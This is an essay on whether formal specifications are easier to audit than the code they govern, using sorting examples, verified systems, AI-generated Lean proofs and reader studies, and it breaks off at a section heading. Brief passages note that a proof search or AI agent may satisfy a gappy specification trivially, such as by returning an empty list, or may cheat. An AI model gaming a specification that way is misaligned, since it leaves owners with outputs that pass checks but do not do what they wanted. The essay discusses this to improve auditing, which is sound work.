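# Whether a formal specification is easier to audit than the output it governs

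## What a proof leaves for people to check

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, circuit or other artefact meets a written requirement. The requirement is written as a *specification*, which states what an *output* must satisfy, in a language with exact rules of meaning. The output is whatever someone delivers and uses, usually a program but sometimes a plan, a controller for a machine, or a mathematical proof. For a mathematical proof, the specification is the statement of the theorem. When the output is a program, a formal proof links it to the specification through small steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A *proof checker* is a small program that goes through these steps and accepts or rejects the proof.

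Until recently people had to write such proofs largely by hand, and few did. Language models can now write the program and the proof together, so someone may receive several thousand lines of code that no person has read, along with a proof that the checker accepts. They don't need to read the code to know that it meets its specification, but people still have to audit the specification to decide whether it captures what its owner wanted. An *audit* here is an examination, with or without tools, that ends in acceptance or rejection. Auditing the specification is not obviously easier than reading the code.

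### Two clauses for a sorting routine

Suppose someone wants a routine *S* that takes a list of numbers and returns it in ascending order. The course chapter *Week 9* specifies this in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that mathematicians use widely. Its definition of a correct sort has two clauses, which must hold for every input list *x*:

1. *S*(*x*) is in ascending order.
2. *S*(*x*) is a permutation of *x*: it contains the same items, each as many times as *x* does.

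The definition takes four lines. The program that follows it, a simple method called insertion sort, takes six, and the proof that the program satisfies the definition takes about sixty. A reader who trusts the checker can skip the proof, but the specification here is hardly shorter than the program. Faster sorting methods are longer and easier to get wrong, while the specification stays the same.

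Without the second clause, a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies the specification, because an empty list has no two items out of order. The proof is trivial, and the checker correctly accepts it. An array cannot shrink, so the program needs a small change. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* uses a loop that overwrites the array with the numbers 1 to *n*, which leaves it in order but destroys the data.

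A second clause that only partly fixes the specification is harder to spot. F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial for another language with a built-in prover, starts from the condition that an item is in the result exactly when it is in the input. A program that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] satisfies this condition, though on a quick read it seems to require that both lists contain the same items. The clause is deliberately weak, and the tutorial later replaces it with one that compares how often each item occurs.

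Explanations in ordinary English are no safer. *Week 9* explains why both clauses are necessary, but wrongly claims that a program returning the empty list would satisfy the permutation clause alone. The empty list is not a permutation of [2, 1]. A program that returns its input unchanged would satisfy that clause. The formal definition is correct, and the error is in the explanation, which Lean does not check.

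### Verification and validation

*Verification* shows that insertion sort satisfies the two clauses, while *validation* shows that the clauses are what the owner wants, which no proof can do. W. D. Maurer, a computer scientist who defended program proofs, made this distinction in a letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Programmers can prove that a program meets its specification, he wrote, but "we have no way of proving what users want". His example was a payment system that posts a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it shouldn't. In his experience, wrong specifications were usually more common than programs that failed to meet their specifications.

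A specification is *faithful* if it accepts exactly the outputs its owners would accept. The version with one clause is *underspecified* because it accepts outputs they would reject. An *overspecified* one rejects outputs they would accept. Suppose the items are customer records, sorted by surname, and the specification adds that customers with the same surname must keep their earlier order (programmers call this a stable sort). If the owner doesn't care about that order, the extra clause rejects outputs the owner would accept. If the owner has just sorted the records by first name and wants to keep that order within each surname, the clause is essential, and the version without it is underspecified. Whether the same formula is wrong therefore depends only on the owner's purpose. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness.

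Even for bare numbers, where the two clauses determine the result completely, they place no limit on running time. A program that tries every ordering until it finds an ascending one satisfies both clauses, but for 20 different numbers it may have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. That would take 77 years at a billion orderings per second.

People also discover overspecification and underspecification differently. Suppose the first clause mistakenly requires each item to be strictly smaller than the next. No permutation of [2, 2] can satisfy that, so the proof fails and somebody looks for the reason. Milder overspecification may go unnoticed, but the owner still gets an acceptable program. Leaving out a clause makes the proof easier, and nothing about it looks odd. Underspecification is therefore the error to worry about for someone who relies on a proof to accept a program.

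### What stays trusted

Even after a proof has been accepted, an auditor must read more than a single formula. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, splits belief in such a proof into two questions. A machine can answer the formal question of whether it really is a proof, but a person must answer the informal question of what it proves. That requires reading the statement, any outstanding assumptions, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions. The lemmas and the definitions used only inside the proof can stay unread.

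In the sorting example, the definitions are those of "ascending" and "permutation". *Week 9* describes the first as a condition on each adjacent pair of items, but the underlying Lean definition compares every item with every later one. The two conditions are equivalent for "less than or equal to" because that relation is transitive, so an auditor who relied on the description would be right by luck. They can differ for a relation that isn't transitive, such as "differs by at most one", where [1, 2, 3] passes the adjacent test but fails the other.

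People also have to trust the checker, but Pollack proposed reducing the trust required by keeping it simple enough to read and rechecking important proofs with a second, independent one. Lean's current manual describes a tool called comparator that makes this routine. The person who wants the result writes a challenge file, which contains the statement and a blank where the proof should go. Someone else, possibly hostile, submits a solution. The tool confirms that the statement and all its definitions match the challenge exactly, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and (in its strictest setting) that several independently written checkers accept it. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones and recommends this procedure for them. Its list of what can still go wrong includes flaws in the logic, a bug that all the checkers share,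 and human error in the challenge file. The first two are remote possibilities, but an ordinary user is likely to make a mistake in the challenge file.

Finally, people have to check the assumptions about the world that lie outside the formula, for instance that the list in the computer is the one the owner meant, or that the hardware behaves as described.

### Two audits, compared

An owner who wants a correct output can thus either audit the output directly, or obtain a specification and a proof and audit the specification. Each job takes effort and has a *miss rate*, the share of faulty items that the auditor accepts.

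Let *f*ₒ be the share of outputs that are faulty before any audit, and *m*ₒ the share of those faults that a direct audit misses. Then a share *f*ₒ*m*ₒ of all outputs is faulty and gets through. On the formal route, let *f*ₛ be the share of specifications that are underspecified, and *m*ₛ the share of those that auditors miss. A gap in the specification does harm only if the program goes wrong in a way the gap allows, which happens with probability *q*. The share of all outputs that are faulty and get through is then *f*ₛ*m*ₛ*q*, plus whatever comes from a faulty checker or a false assumption about the world.

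In an invented example, one program in ten is faulty and readers miss 40 percent of the faulty ones, so 4 programs in 100 are accepted with a fault. Readers could instead audit a specification that each program is proved to meet. If one specification in five has a gap, readers miss half of the gaps, and half of the missed gaps lead to a faulty program, then 5 programs in 100 are accepted with a fault. The owner is slightly worse off, despite the work of producing a specification and a proof, unless auditing the specification took much less time than auditing the program. Formalizing a task helps only if auditing the specification takes less effort or is more accurate, by enough to justify the work of formalizing.

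The probability *q* depends on who or what writes the program. A human programmer would keep all the items in the list even if nobody had written the second clause. Without that clause, a search process that stops at the first program the checker accepts may produce one that just returns the empty list, because that is about the shortest program there is.

Pollack points out that anyone who reads a conventional proof must understand the theorem's statement anyway, so auditing the statement is only part of the work they already do. This suggests that formalization automatically leaves people less to check. The argument is persuasive for mathematics, provided that the statement is no harder to read in Lean than in a journal. It applies less well to software, because a person reviewing a sorting program compares it with their own idea of sorting and may never see a formal postcondition. For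 them, the specification is another text to read, in a formal language they would not otherwise need.

### Kleppmann's prediction and the objection of 1979

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) expects formal verification to become normal soon, and programmers to stop looking at AI-written code, just as they don't look at the machine code a compiler produces. His argument is mostly about labor. The seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C as of 2009, and its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, or about half a working day for each line of code. If AI writes the proofs, that labor falls sharply. The model can hallucinate without doing harm, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

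Kleppmann acknowledges that the challenge moves to defining the specification, and that reading and writing one still take expertise and careful thought. He adds that writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand, which is surely true. But the case for no longer reading the code depends on whether the specification is easier to read than the code, and he offers no evidence that it is.

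*Kirk, Scotty, and Spock*, a post on mmapped.blog, gives a worked example in favor of auditing the specification. In it, an AI agent writes a routine for fast exponentiation in SPARK, a language whose tools check code against contracts. The interface, which holds the specification, is about a quarter of the code, and the blogger would review only that part after a quick glance at the rest to make sure the agent hadn't cheated. Exponentiation is easy to specify because it has an obvious definition. Even so, the last and most general version of the interface contains three algebraic laws that the prover assumes without proof. Anyone who used the routine with an operation that breaks these laws, such as subtraction, would be giving the prover false premises, so an auditor has to notice the laws as well as the postcondition.

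*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), the classic case against program verification, argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of retelling, reusing and generalizing it, and that nobody will ever do this for the proof of a program. The second claim is a weaker objection now, because software can check a proof however tedious it is. The paper's forecast that a real program would never earn the message "VERIFIED" was also wrong. Leslie Lamport, looking back on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979) about the paper, wrote that it made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions.

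De Millo and colleagues' remarks on specifications have held up better. A program's requirements start out informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other "must necessarily be informal". They called real specifications "long and complex and peculiar", unlike the one for sorting. The French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and specifications of compilers and operating systems filled volumes that nobody believed to be complete. Often the specification was about as large as the system, and it changed daily or hourly. They observed that important theorems tend to be easy to state. A statement full of conditions and special cases is hard to grasp, so errors in it go unnoticed.

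Another objection is that proving a program matches its specification is useful only if the two have independent origins. This matters for AI agents because, in the workflow that mmapped.blog recommends, the agent derives both from the same request. If it misreads the request, the proof may show only that the program and specification share the same mistake, leaving the person who reads the specification as the only independent check.

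Joshua Turner, one of the letter writers of 1979, took the point about size further, arguing that a machine-readable specification is itself a program, open to all the usual mistakes. De Millo and colleagues replied that if writing specifications were less error-prone than programming, there would be no reason to bother with the program. This reply fails for sorting, because the two clauses of the specification describe the result without giving a usable method, so its reader doesn't have to check the method, where most of the bugs are. The reply is strong for the railway payroll, because the 3,000 rates have to appear in both the specification and the program, and there is little method to leave out.

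## How much text the auditor must read

The sorting routine and the railway payroll are at opposite ends of a range. How much an auditor has to read depends mostly on what the specification can leave out and how many definitions the rest relies on.

### Leaving out the method

Take the whole-number square root of *n*, meaning the largest whole number whose square does not exceed *n*. One line specifies the result *r*:

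*r*² ≤ *n* < (*r* + 1)²

For each *n* from zero upward, exactly one whole number satisfies this condition, so the specification can leave out the method of finding it without letting a wrong answer through. A programmer can count up from zero, repeatedly halve an interval or use Newton's method, and can add optimizations for a particular processor, without making the specification longer.

Similarly, someone who writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, describes the rows they want and leaves the database to work out how to find them. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* recommends such queries as a model for programming in general, because they are easy to read and leave plenty of room for different implementations. But people also want speed, and the query doesn't limit how long the database may take, so when it runs slowly they may have to inspect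 the plan the database chose.

### Leaving out behavior

A specification also gets shorter when its author leaves something unconstrained. The specification of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel in Kleppmann's argument, did this for the scheduler, which decides what the processor runs next. In the version that *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues, 2009) describes, the scheduler may pick any task ready to run or leave the processor idle. Those few lines are much simpler than C code that tracks priorities, but a kernel that always left the processor idle would also satisfy them.

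The seL4 specification allows a kernel that leaves the machine idle. The seL4 programmers had no reason to write one, so the gap did no harm in that case, but an auditor who accepts the specification has accepted that behavior too. An omission like this is safe only if the owner would be content with every behavior it allows. To judge that, the auditor has to consider what the specification leaves out.

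### When little can be left out

Suppose a tax law charges 10 percent on income up to 10,000, 20 percent on the part between 10,000 and 40,000, and 40 percent on the rest. A program that computes the tax and any faithful specification both contain two thresholds and three rates. The specification can't be much shorter than the program, because the method it could omit is only a little multiplication and addition, and the law leaves nothing open. Allowances and exceptions make both texts longer.

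A shorter specification could instead require only that a higher income never means a lower tax and that a pay rise never leaves anyone with less money. Both conditions are worth checking, but a program that charges no tax at all would satisfy them.

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues that anyone who makes a document precise enough to generate a working program reliably ends up writing code or something close to it. The example is Symphony, a program for coordinating coding agents, which OpenAI published with a specification in English and a suggestion that readers have an agent build their own version. The specification lists database fields one by one, includes whole passages of pseudocode, and is a sixth as long as OpenAI's implementation. Gonzalez had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, build Symphony from it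 in the language Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

One failed build is weak evidence for such a general claim. Gonzalez calls the document AI-written slop, so the failure may be due to a bad specification or to the agent, and not show how long a good specification needs to be. The essay also cites YAML, a file format with a very detailed specification and a test suite, and most YAML implementations still don't fully follow the specification. A proof would catch that kind of failure. A better argument for Gonzalez is the Symphony document's rule for retrying a failed task: wait ten seconds, then twice as long after each further failure, up to five minutes. If the owner wants exactly that schedule, nothing much shorter than the formula will express it.

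The best reply is Hillel Wayne's *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, which answers the comic strip that Gonzalez's essay expands on. Wayne treats a specification as a set of possible programs and code as one member of that set, so the two differ whenever the set has more than one member. For example, a request for a tool that converts miles to kilometers leaves open the programming language, the layout and whether a mile is 1.6 or 1.609 kilometers. The request is still sufficient if the person who made it is happy with whatever program they get.

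That refutes the slogan, but a footnote limits how much it helps an auditor. Wayne counts only implementations made in good faith, which excludes a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. A proof checker would accept that converter unless the specification ruled out the mining. A request that is detailed enough for a cooperative programmer can therefore be too short to use as the test for accepting a program nobody has read, and the auditor must also read whatever clauses are added to close the gap.

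Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* goes further than Gonzalez and says that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer than the program and harder to write, but it gives no measurements. Measurements do exist for verified systems, and in those the specification is shorter than the program, though not by as much as the sorting example might suggest.

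### Line counts from verified systems

Besides seL4, the table covers CompCert, a verified C compiler, and IronFleet, a project that verified two distributed systems. The figures come from the paper that introduced each project: Klein and colleagues for seL4; Leroy (2009), *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, for CompCert; and Hawblitzel, Howell, Kapritsos and colleagues (2015), *IronFleet*, for IronFleet. Both seL4 and CompCert have grown since.

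| System | Lines of specification | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Specification per 100 lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 4,900 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 56 |
| CompCert (2009) | about 4,200 | about 5,900 | about 32,000 | 71 |
| IronFleet (2015) | about 1,400 | 5,114 | 39,253 | 27 |

An auditor who reads the specification instead of the code has about a third to three quarters fewer lines to read. That saving is useful, but it could easily disappear if a line of logic takes twice as long to read as a line of C. The biggest saving comes from not reading the proof, but someone auditing the code directly would not need to read the proof either.

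The counts are rough because the projects included different things in "specification." CompCert's theorem is short, and states roughly that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. The 4,200 lines counted for CompCert define what programs mean in each language the compiler passes through. An auditor needs only the definitions for the source language and the final machine language, because the rest serve only the proof. The seL4 count, by contrast, is too low because it omits the formal definition of C, without which "the C code meets the specification" has no exact meaning. In IronFleet, the top-level descriptions of the two systems take only 85 and 34 lines. The rest of the 1,400 lines include the interface to the network and operating system, which the proof assumes is correct.

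Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, doesn't fit these columns. Its engineers wrote a model of it in Lean, proved properties of the model, and then tested the production code against the model on random inputs. The model is itself a program, though simpler than the production code, and an auditor who wants to know what Cedar guarantees has to read both the model and the properties. The Imperial page gives the size of Cedar and similar projects as tens of thousands of lines, without separating specification from proof.

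In *Formal Specifications Better Than Function Points for Code Sizing*, Staples, Kolanski, Klein and colleagues (2013) examined whether specification length is related to code length within the seL4 kernel. For each function that the kernel offers to programs, they counted the relevant lines of the formal specifications and of the source code, both in a standard format. They also used the user manual to score each function in function points, which measure size by how data moves in and out. Functions with longer specifications tended to have longer code, and the relation was strong and statistically significant. The function-point scores had no significant relation to the length of either.

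Within seL4, the specification grows with the code, whereas a specification for sorting stays the same size however long the code is. Whatever makes a kernel function long to program also seems to make it long to specify, perhaps because much of a kernel's work is updating records, which leaves little algorithm for a specification to omit. This relation may not hold for other teams, since seL4 is one system and its designers developed the specification and the code together. The whole table also has a selection effect, because people chose to verify software they thought they could specify, and nobody has comparable figures for a payroll.

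### Counting the definitions underneath

Pollack's rule is that the reader must know every definition the statement depends on. To count how much text that is, the auditor looks up the definition of each name in the statement, then of each new name found in those definitions, and continues until only names the auditor already trusts are left. The count excludes proofs, even those in the same file.

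An auditor may need to check the definitions of even familiar terms. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. It looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Only someone who knows how Lean defines the natural numbers can see the fault, though Xena expects any mathematician competent in Lean to spot this one.

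In other cases the definitions are long. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. A company named Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. The theorem takes up a few lines in a file that imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. Xena estimates that about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that fix the theorem's meaning, including those of all the sporadic groups. An auditor who doesn't already trust the library must read those 5,600 lines, which are longer than the whole specification of seL4. As of November 2026 the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

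The blogger thinks the best evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is reasonable, because if somebody had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real one would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. But the argument fails for an entry that is too broad. If one of the "families" accidentally included every simple group, the theorem would be trivial to prove.

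A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. These lines are needed to state the conjecture, not to prove it, because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the necessary concepts.

### The Riemann hypothesis, counted

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathlib already had a two-line formal statement of the hypothesis, which is that every complex number *s* with ζ(*s*) = 0, other than 1 and the negative even integers, has real part ½.

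Everything in that sentence is school or first-year university mathematics except ζ. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, explain that the library builds it in three steps:

1. Λ₀(*s*) = ∫ (*t*^(*s*/2) + *t*^((1−*s*)/2)) · (θ(*it*) − 1)/2 · d*t*/*t*, with *t* running from 1 to infinity
2. Λ(*s*) = Λ₀(*s*) − 1/*s* − 1/(1 − *s*)
3. ζ(*s*) = π^(*s*/2) · Λ(*s*) / Γ(*s*/2), with a correction at *s* = 0

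This brings in two new functions. θ(*it*) is the sum of e^(−π*n*²*t*) over all whole numbers *n*, positive and negative, and Γ extends the factorial to complex numbers. Their definitions rely on infinite sums, complex powers and the theory of integration, which in turn rely on the construction of the real numbers. In the library, the definition and properties of θ take about 900 lines, and extending ζ and its relatives to the whole complex plane takes another 3,300. Those totals include proofs, which the auditor can skip. But Loeffler and Stoll deliberately worked in more generality than ζ required, so a reader who follows the definitions has to understand a wider family of functions and then identify ζ within it.

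Textbooks characterize ζ as the only function that is complex-differentiable everywhere except at 1 and equals 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … wherever the real part of *s* is greater than 1. Mathlib contains machine-checked proofs that its ζ has both properties. An auditor can read the shorter statements of those two theorems instead of the three steps, and never look at θ or Γ, because any function with both properties is ζ. The auditor still has to know how Lean defines an infinite sum, a complex power and a derivative.

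The shortcut doesn't cover *s* = 1, where ζ has no value in ordinary mathematics. Lean requires a value at every point and sets 1/0 to 0 by convention, so step 2 produces a meaningless number there. The first statement that Loeffler announced didn't exclude *s* = 1. The mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if the meaningless number were zero, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would be false for a reason unrelated to primes. A computation that the paper calls lengthy and delicate showed that the number is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The original statement was therefore equivalent to the correct one. The clause "*s* is not 1" is still useful because with it an auditor doesn't need to know any of this.

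Alpöge's release also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of ζ. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines for the statements of all five theorems, or 24 with the list of axioms. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a program as an independent check, and it went through the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, lemmas and so on) that the theorems depend on. An auditor could hardly check an output this large directly. Rubinstein's guide to the proof for human readers, written with AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright.

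Hardly anyone had to read all the text behind the statement about ζ, because others already had. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), which certified the result a day after the release, relied on the vetting that experts in Lean and number theory had already given Mathlib's statement. Volunteers put that statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Experts had not already vetted the three statements about L-functions that the release added.

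Even a careful audit applies only to one version of the library. A rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, using a byte-for-byte identical statement file but a different version of Mathlib. According to Artificial Wasteland, Andrew Sutherland of MIT compared the two and found that the top-level definitions agree while some lower ones differ, though he did not formally check equivalence. A real difference in meaning seems very unlikely here, but it would be less unlikely in a younger library or a company's own code.

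Shared definitions spread the work of reading them across everyone who uses them. On the same principle, the problems sought for Lean's public benchmark for AI formalization are ones that people can state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, in Communications of the ACM, calls for eight to ten large specifications of common software components, such as operating-system kernels and databases, and estimates they would take 100 to 120 person-years. These specifications would be long, but many projects could rely on the same audit. They wouldn't help with rules specific to one company's payroll.

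### Twelve statements and 249 pages

On 1 August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof, OpenAI published ten results on long-open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a 249-page collection of manuscripts with Lean proofs of all ten results. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes an index file in OpenAI's repository that lists twelve main results, each with the name of its formal statement and the axioms it uses. An auditor would read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

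The comparison understates how much the auditor must read on the formal route, because the figure of twelve counts only the headline statements, not the definitions they rely on. One of the results is that a non-sofic group exists. Roughly, a group is sofic if shuffles of finitely many objects can imitate any finite part of its multiplication as closely as one likes. "Some group is not sofic" is a single line, and nearly all its meaning is in the definition of "sofic". If that definition accidentally required perfect imitation instead of close imitation, the line would look the same but state something mathematicians have known for decades.

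The list also doesn't show that anyone has done the reading. noze found that the same file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", and took this to mean that peer review had not begun. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model that found the arguments also formalized them, with some help from OpenAI's staff, so the formal statements didn't come from an independent source.

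Anyone who wants to rely on the manuscripts also has to read each formal statement and compare it with the theorem in the text. In October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger collection of 722 papers, 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4.

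## How well people read formal specifications

A short specification is little help to an auditor who misunderstands it. Researchers have tested readers of formal specifications since the 1990s, at first by asking what a specification means and later by asking whether it is right. Judging whether a specification is right is closer to an audit, but the best comparison between a specification and a program comes from the research on comprehension.

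### The same system in Z and in Java

*Exploring the Barriers to Formal Specification* (Snook, 2001) describes an experiment that Snook and Rachel Harrison published as an article in 2004. Eighteen second-year computer science students read a specification of vehicles moving along roads and across junctions, written in Z, a notation built on set theory and logic. Another 18 read a Java program for the same system. The students had taken courses of similar length in both languages, and neither text had comments. Each student described in English what the text represented. A marker who didn't know which text the student had read gave one mark for each of 22 listed points the student mentioned.

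Readers of Z averaged about 8.3 marks and readers of Java about 8.9, a difference of 6 percent. Because the groups were small, the true difference could be larger, and Snook could say with 95 percent confidence only that the Z average would be at most 25 percent below the Java average. Snook concluded that formal specifications are no harder to understand than code.

This is decent evidence against the belief that only mathematicians can read formal notation. It is weaker evidence about auditing, because Snook gave the Z and the Java the same structure so that only the notation would differ. That removed the main advantage of a specification, its ability to leave out the method. Both groups also mentioned only about 40 percent of the points, so neither text was easy.

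Snook had tested the Java program but only inspected the Z specification, and afterwards found three errors in it. Two were trivial, such as spaces in a name where Z requires underscores. The third was more serious, because two parts of the specification used a block of conditions as if it were a function. None of the 18 readers mentioned these errors. They were describing the system, not looking for faults, and Snook assumes that they worked out the intended meaning. That is a sensible way to read a description, but an auditor who corrects a text without saying so ends up approving something other than what it says. A type checker could have helped here, and Snook used one on the corrected version.

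### Names, comments and layout

Some specifications are easier to read than others with exactly the same meaning. Finney (1998), in *The Application of Software Metrics to the area of Formal Specification*, tested this on students with several versions of a Z specification for adding a user to a network. Its main conditions were:

1. *n?* ∈ *Unused_Ids*
2. *name?* ∉ dom *Users*
3. *Unused_Ids′* = *Unused_Ids* \ {*n?*}
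4. *Users′* = *Users* ∪ {*name?* ↦ *n?*}

A question mark means an input, and a prime means the value after the operation. The identity number must be unused and the name must be new. The operation then removes the number from the set of unused numbers and adds the name, paired with its number, to the set of users. Other versions called the two sets *Avids* and *Net*, left out the English comments, or merged the blocks of conditions into one.

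The students answered three questions, including one about which set's size gives the number of current users. Of the first 62 students, 20 answered all three correctly and 19 answered none. Finney then extended the experiment to 147 students. Average scores were between 1.3 and 1.7 out of 3 with meaningful names, and about 1 or less without them. Comments had no significant effect on the average, though they made a perfect score more likely. Proof checkers don't use the meaning of names, so a name can mislead a reader without affecting the proof.

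In another of Finney's experiments, 65 students who had just had about 40 hours of teaching in Z read a longer specification, for a company telephone directory. They had an hour to answer 20 questions worth 60 marks. Those who read the specification as a single block of 110 lines averaged 20.5 marks. Dividing it into six blocks of about 20 lines raised the average to 26.7, and dividing it into 18 small blocks gave 27.5, which was not significantly better. Even with the best layout, the average was less than half marks, although some students ran out of time before the hardest questions.

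Finney's experiments don't support the conclusion that many aspiring software engineers will never be able to read even the most basic formal specification, whatever their training. Finney didn't design them to test the effect of training, though the classes in the first experiment had received different amounts of it. The class with the least, 26 students who had attended only one three-hour lecture on Z, was the slowest on average. But the directory results suggest that a one-semester course isn't enough to make someone a reliable auditor.

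### Everyday reasoning about formal text

Psychologists already knew that people make systematic errors with words such as "if", "or" and "some". In *Reasoning about formal software specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996) began a series of experiments to test whether symbols with exact definitions prevent those errors. After a pilot with 12 people, they mailed questions to groups of 60 and 40 computer scientists. According to Finney, they found errors in reasoning about Z similar to those people make in ordinary language.

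One such error is *matching bias*, the tendency to treat a case as relevant because it contains the things a rule mentions. Take the rule "if the door is not locked, the alarm is on". Only an unlocked door with the alarm off violates it. Someone with matching bias checks locked doors and alarms that are on, because the rule mentions "locked" and "on", but neither case can violate the rule.

In later experiments, which Snook summarizes, Vinter found that people misread "and", "or" and statements about "all" or "some" in Z much as they misread the equivalent English. Suppose a shop's specification requires that a customer with a faulty item gets "a refund or a replacement". In ordinary speech this usually means one of the two, but the logical symbol for "or" also allows both, so a program that sends both would satisfy the specification. A reader who takes the symbol in its everyday sense will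 approve the specification without noticing this.

The computer scientists also reasoned less strictly when a specification referred to real things, because they relied on what they knew about those things instead of on the formula. This complicates Finney's advice about names. A meaningful name helps readers understand what a specification is about, but it also makes it easier for them to assume a condition that isn't there, such as that a function called "sort" keeps every item in the list.

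*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports that, in research on how well people read formal specifications, years of experience with formal methods best predicted correct interpretation, while short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. It also cites a more favorable study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in which students on a verification course were right 89 percent of the time about Z symbols, 79 percent about logical implications and 63 percent about incomplete operations.

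These errors are regular enough that they might be predictable. *Measuring human inferential complexity in formal specifications* uses the results of such experiments to build a tentative model of which parts of a Z specification trained readers are most likely to misread. An auditor could use a model like this to decide which parts to read more slowly.

### Deciding whether a specification is safe

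Siu and colleagues asked people for a verdict on a specification. Their 62 participants included members of the general public and people from formal methods research groups. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic with time limits, and described the plans of a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The robot wins if it reaches the flag and brings it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Each participant judged 30 specifications, each with a starting position, and chose one of three answers:

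- every plan that meets the specification wins;
- some plan that meets it loses;
- no plan can meet it.

Here is an invented example of the same kind. The robot starts at home, and the flag is ten steps away by a safe route. G[0,30] means "at every step from 0 to 30", F[0,30] means "at one or more steps from 0 to 30", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The specification is:

G[0,30] ¬*NearRed* ∧ F[0,30] *AtFlag* ∧ F[0,30] *AtHome*

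The specification requires the robot never to be near a red player, to be at the flag at some step, and to be at home at some step. The robot starts at home, so it meets the last condition at step 0. A robot that then goes to the flag and stays there meets the specification but loses, so the second answer is correct. A reader who imagines the robot fetching the flag and bringing it back can miss this, because that plan also meets all three conditions.

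A faithful version puts the return inside the condition about the flag:

G[0,30] ¬*NearRed* ∧ F[0,15] (*AtFlag* ∧ F[0,15] *AtHome*)

Now the robot must reach the flag within 15 steps and be home at some point in the 15 steps after that. If the first limit were 5 steps, no plan could meet the specification, and the third answer would be correct. To judge any of these specifications, a reader has to search for a plan that meets every condition and still loses, because finding one that wins doesn't show that the others do.

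The participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50 percent. Participants approved specifications more often than not, both when they were valid and when they allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues call this tendency an affirmation bias, and suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. They saw a similar pattern when they reanalyzed another team's data on students and researchers who had learned linear temporal logic.

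Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The flag example suggests why, since "at some step the robot is at home" has the same gap in English as in symbols. Length and nesting made no significant difference either, but the specifications were all fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

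Thirteen participants described themselves as familiar with formal methods. Greater familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28). The familiar group was very confident, whether their answers were right or wrong, to the same degree. Someone relying on such experts therefore can't use their confidence to decide which approvals to trust.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers, published between 2012 and 2022, that presented temporal logic as something people can interpret. None had tested this on anyone besides the papers' authors.

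### Making readers produce examples

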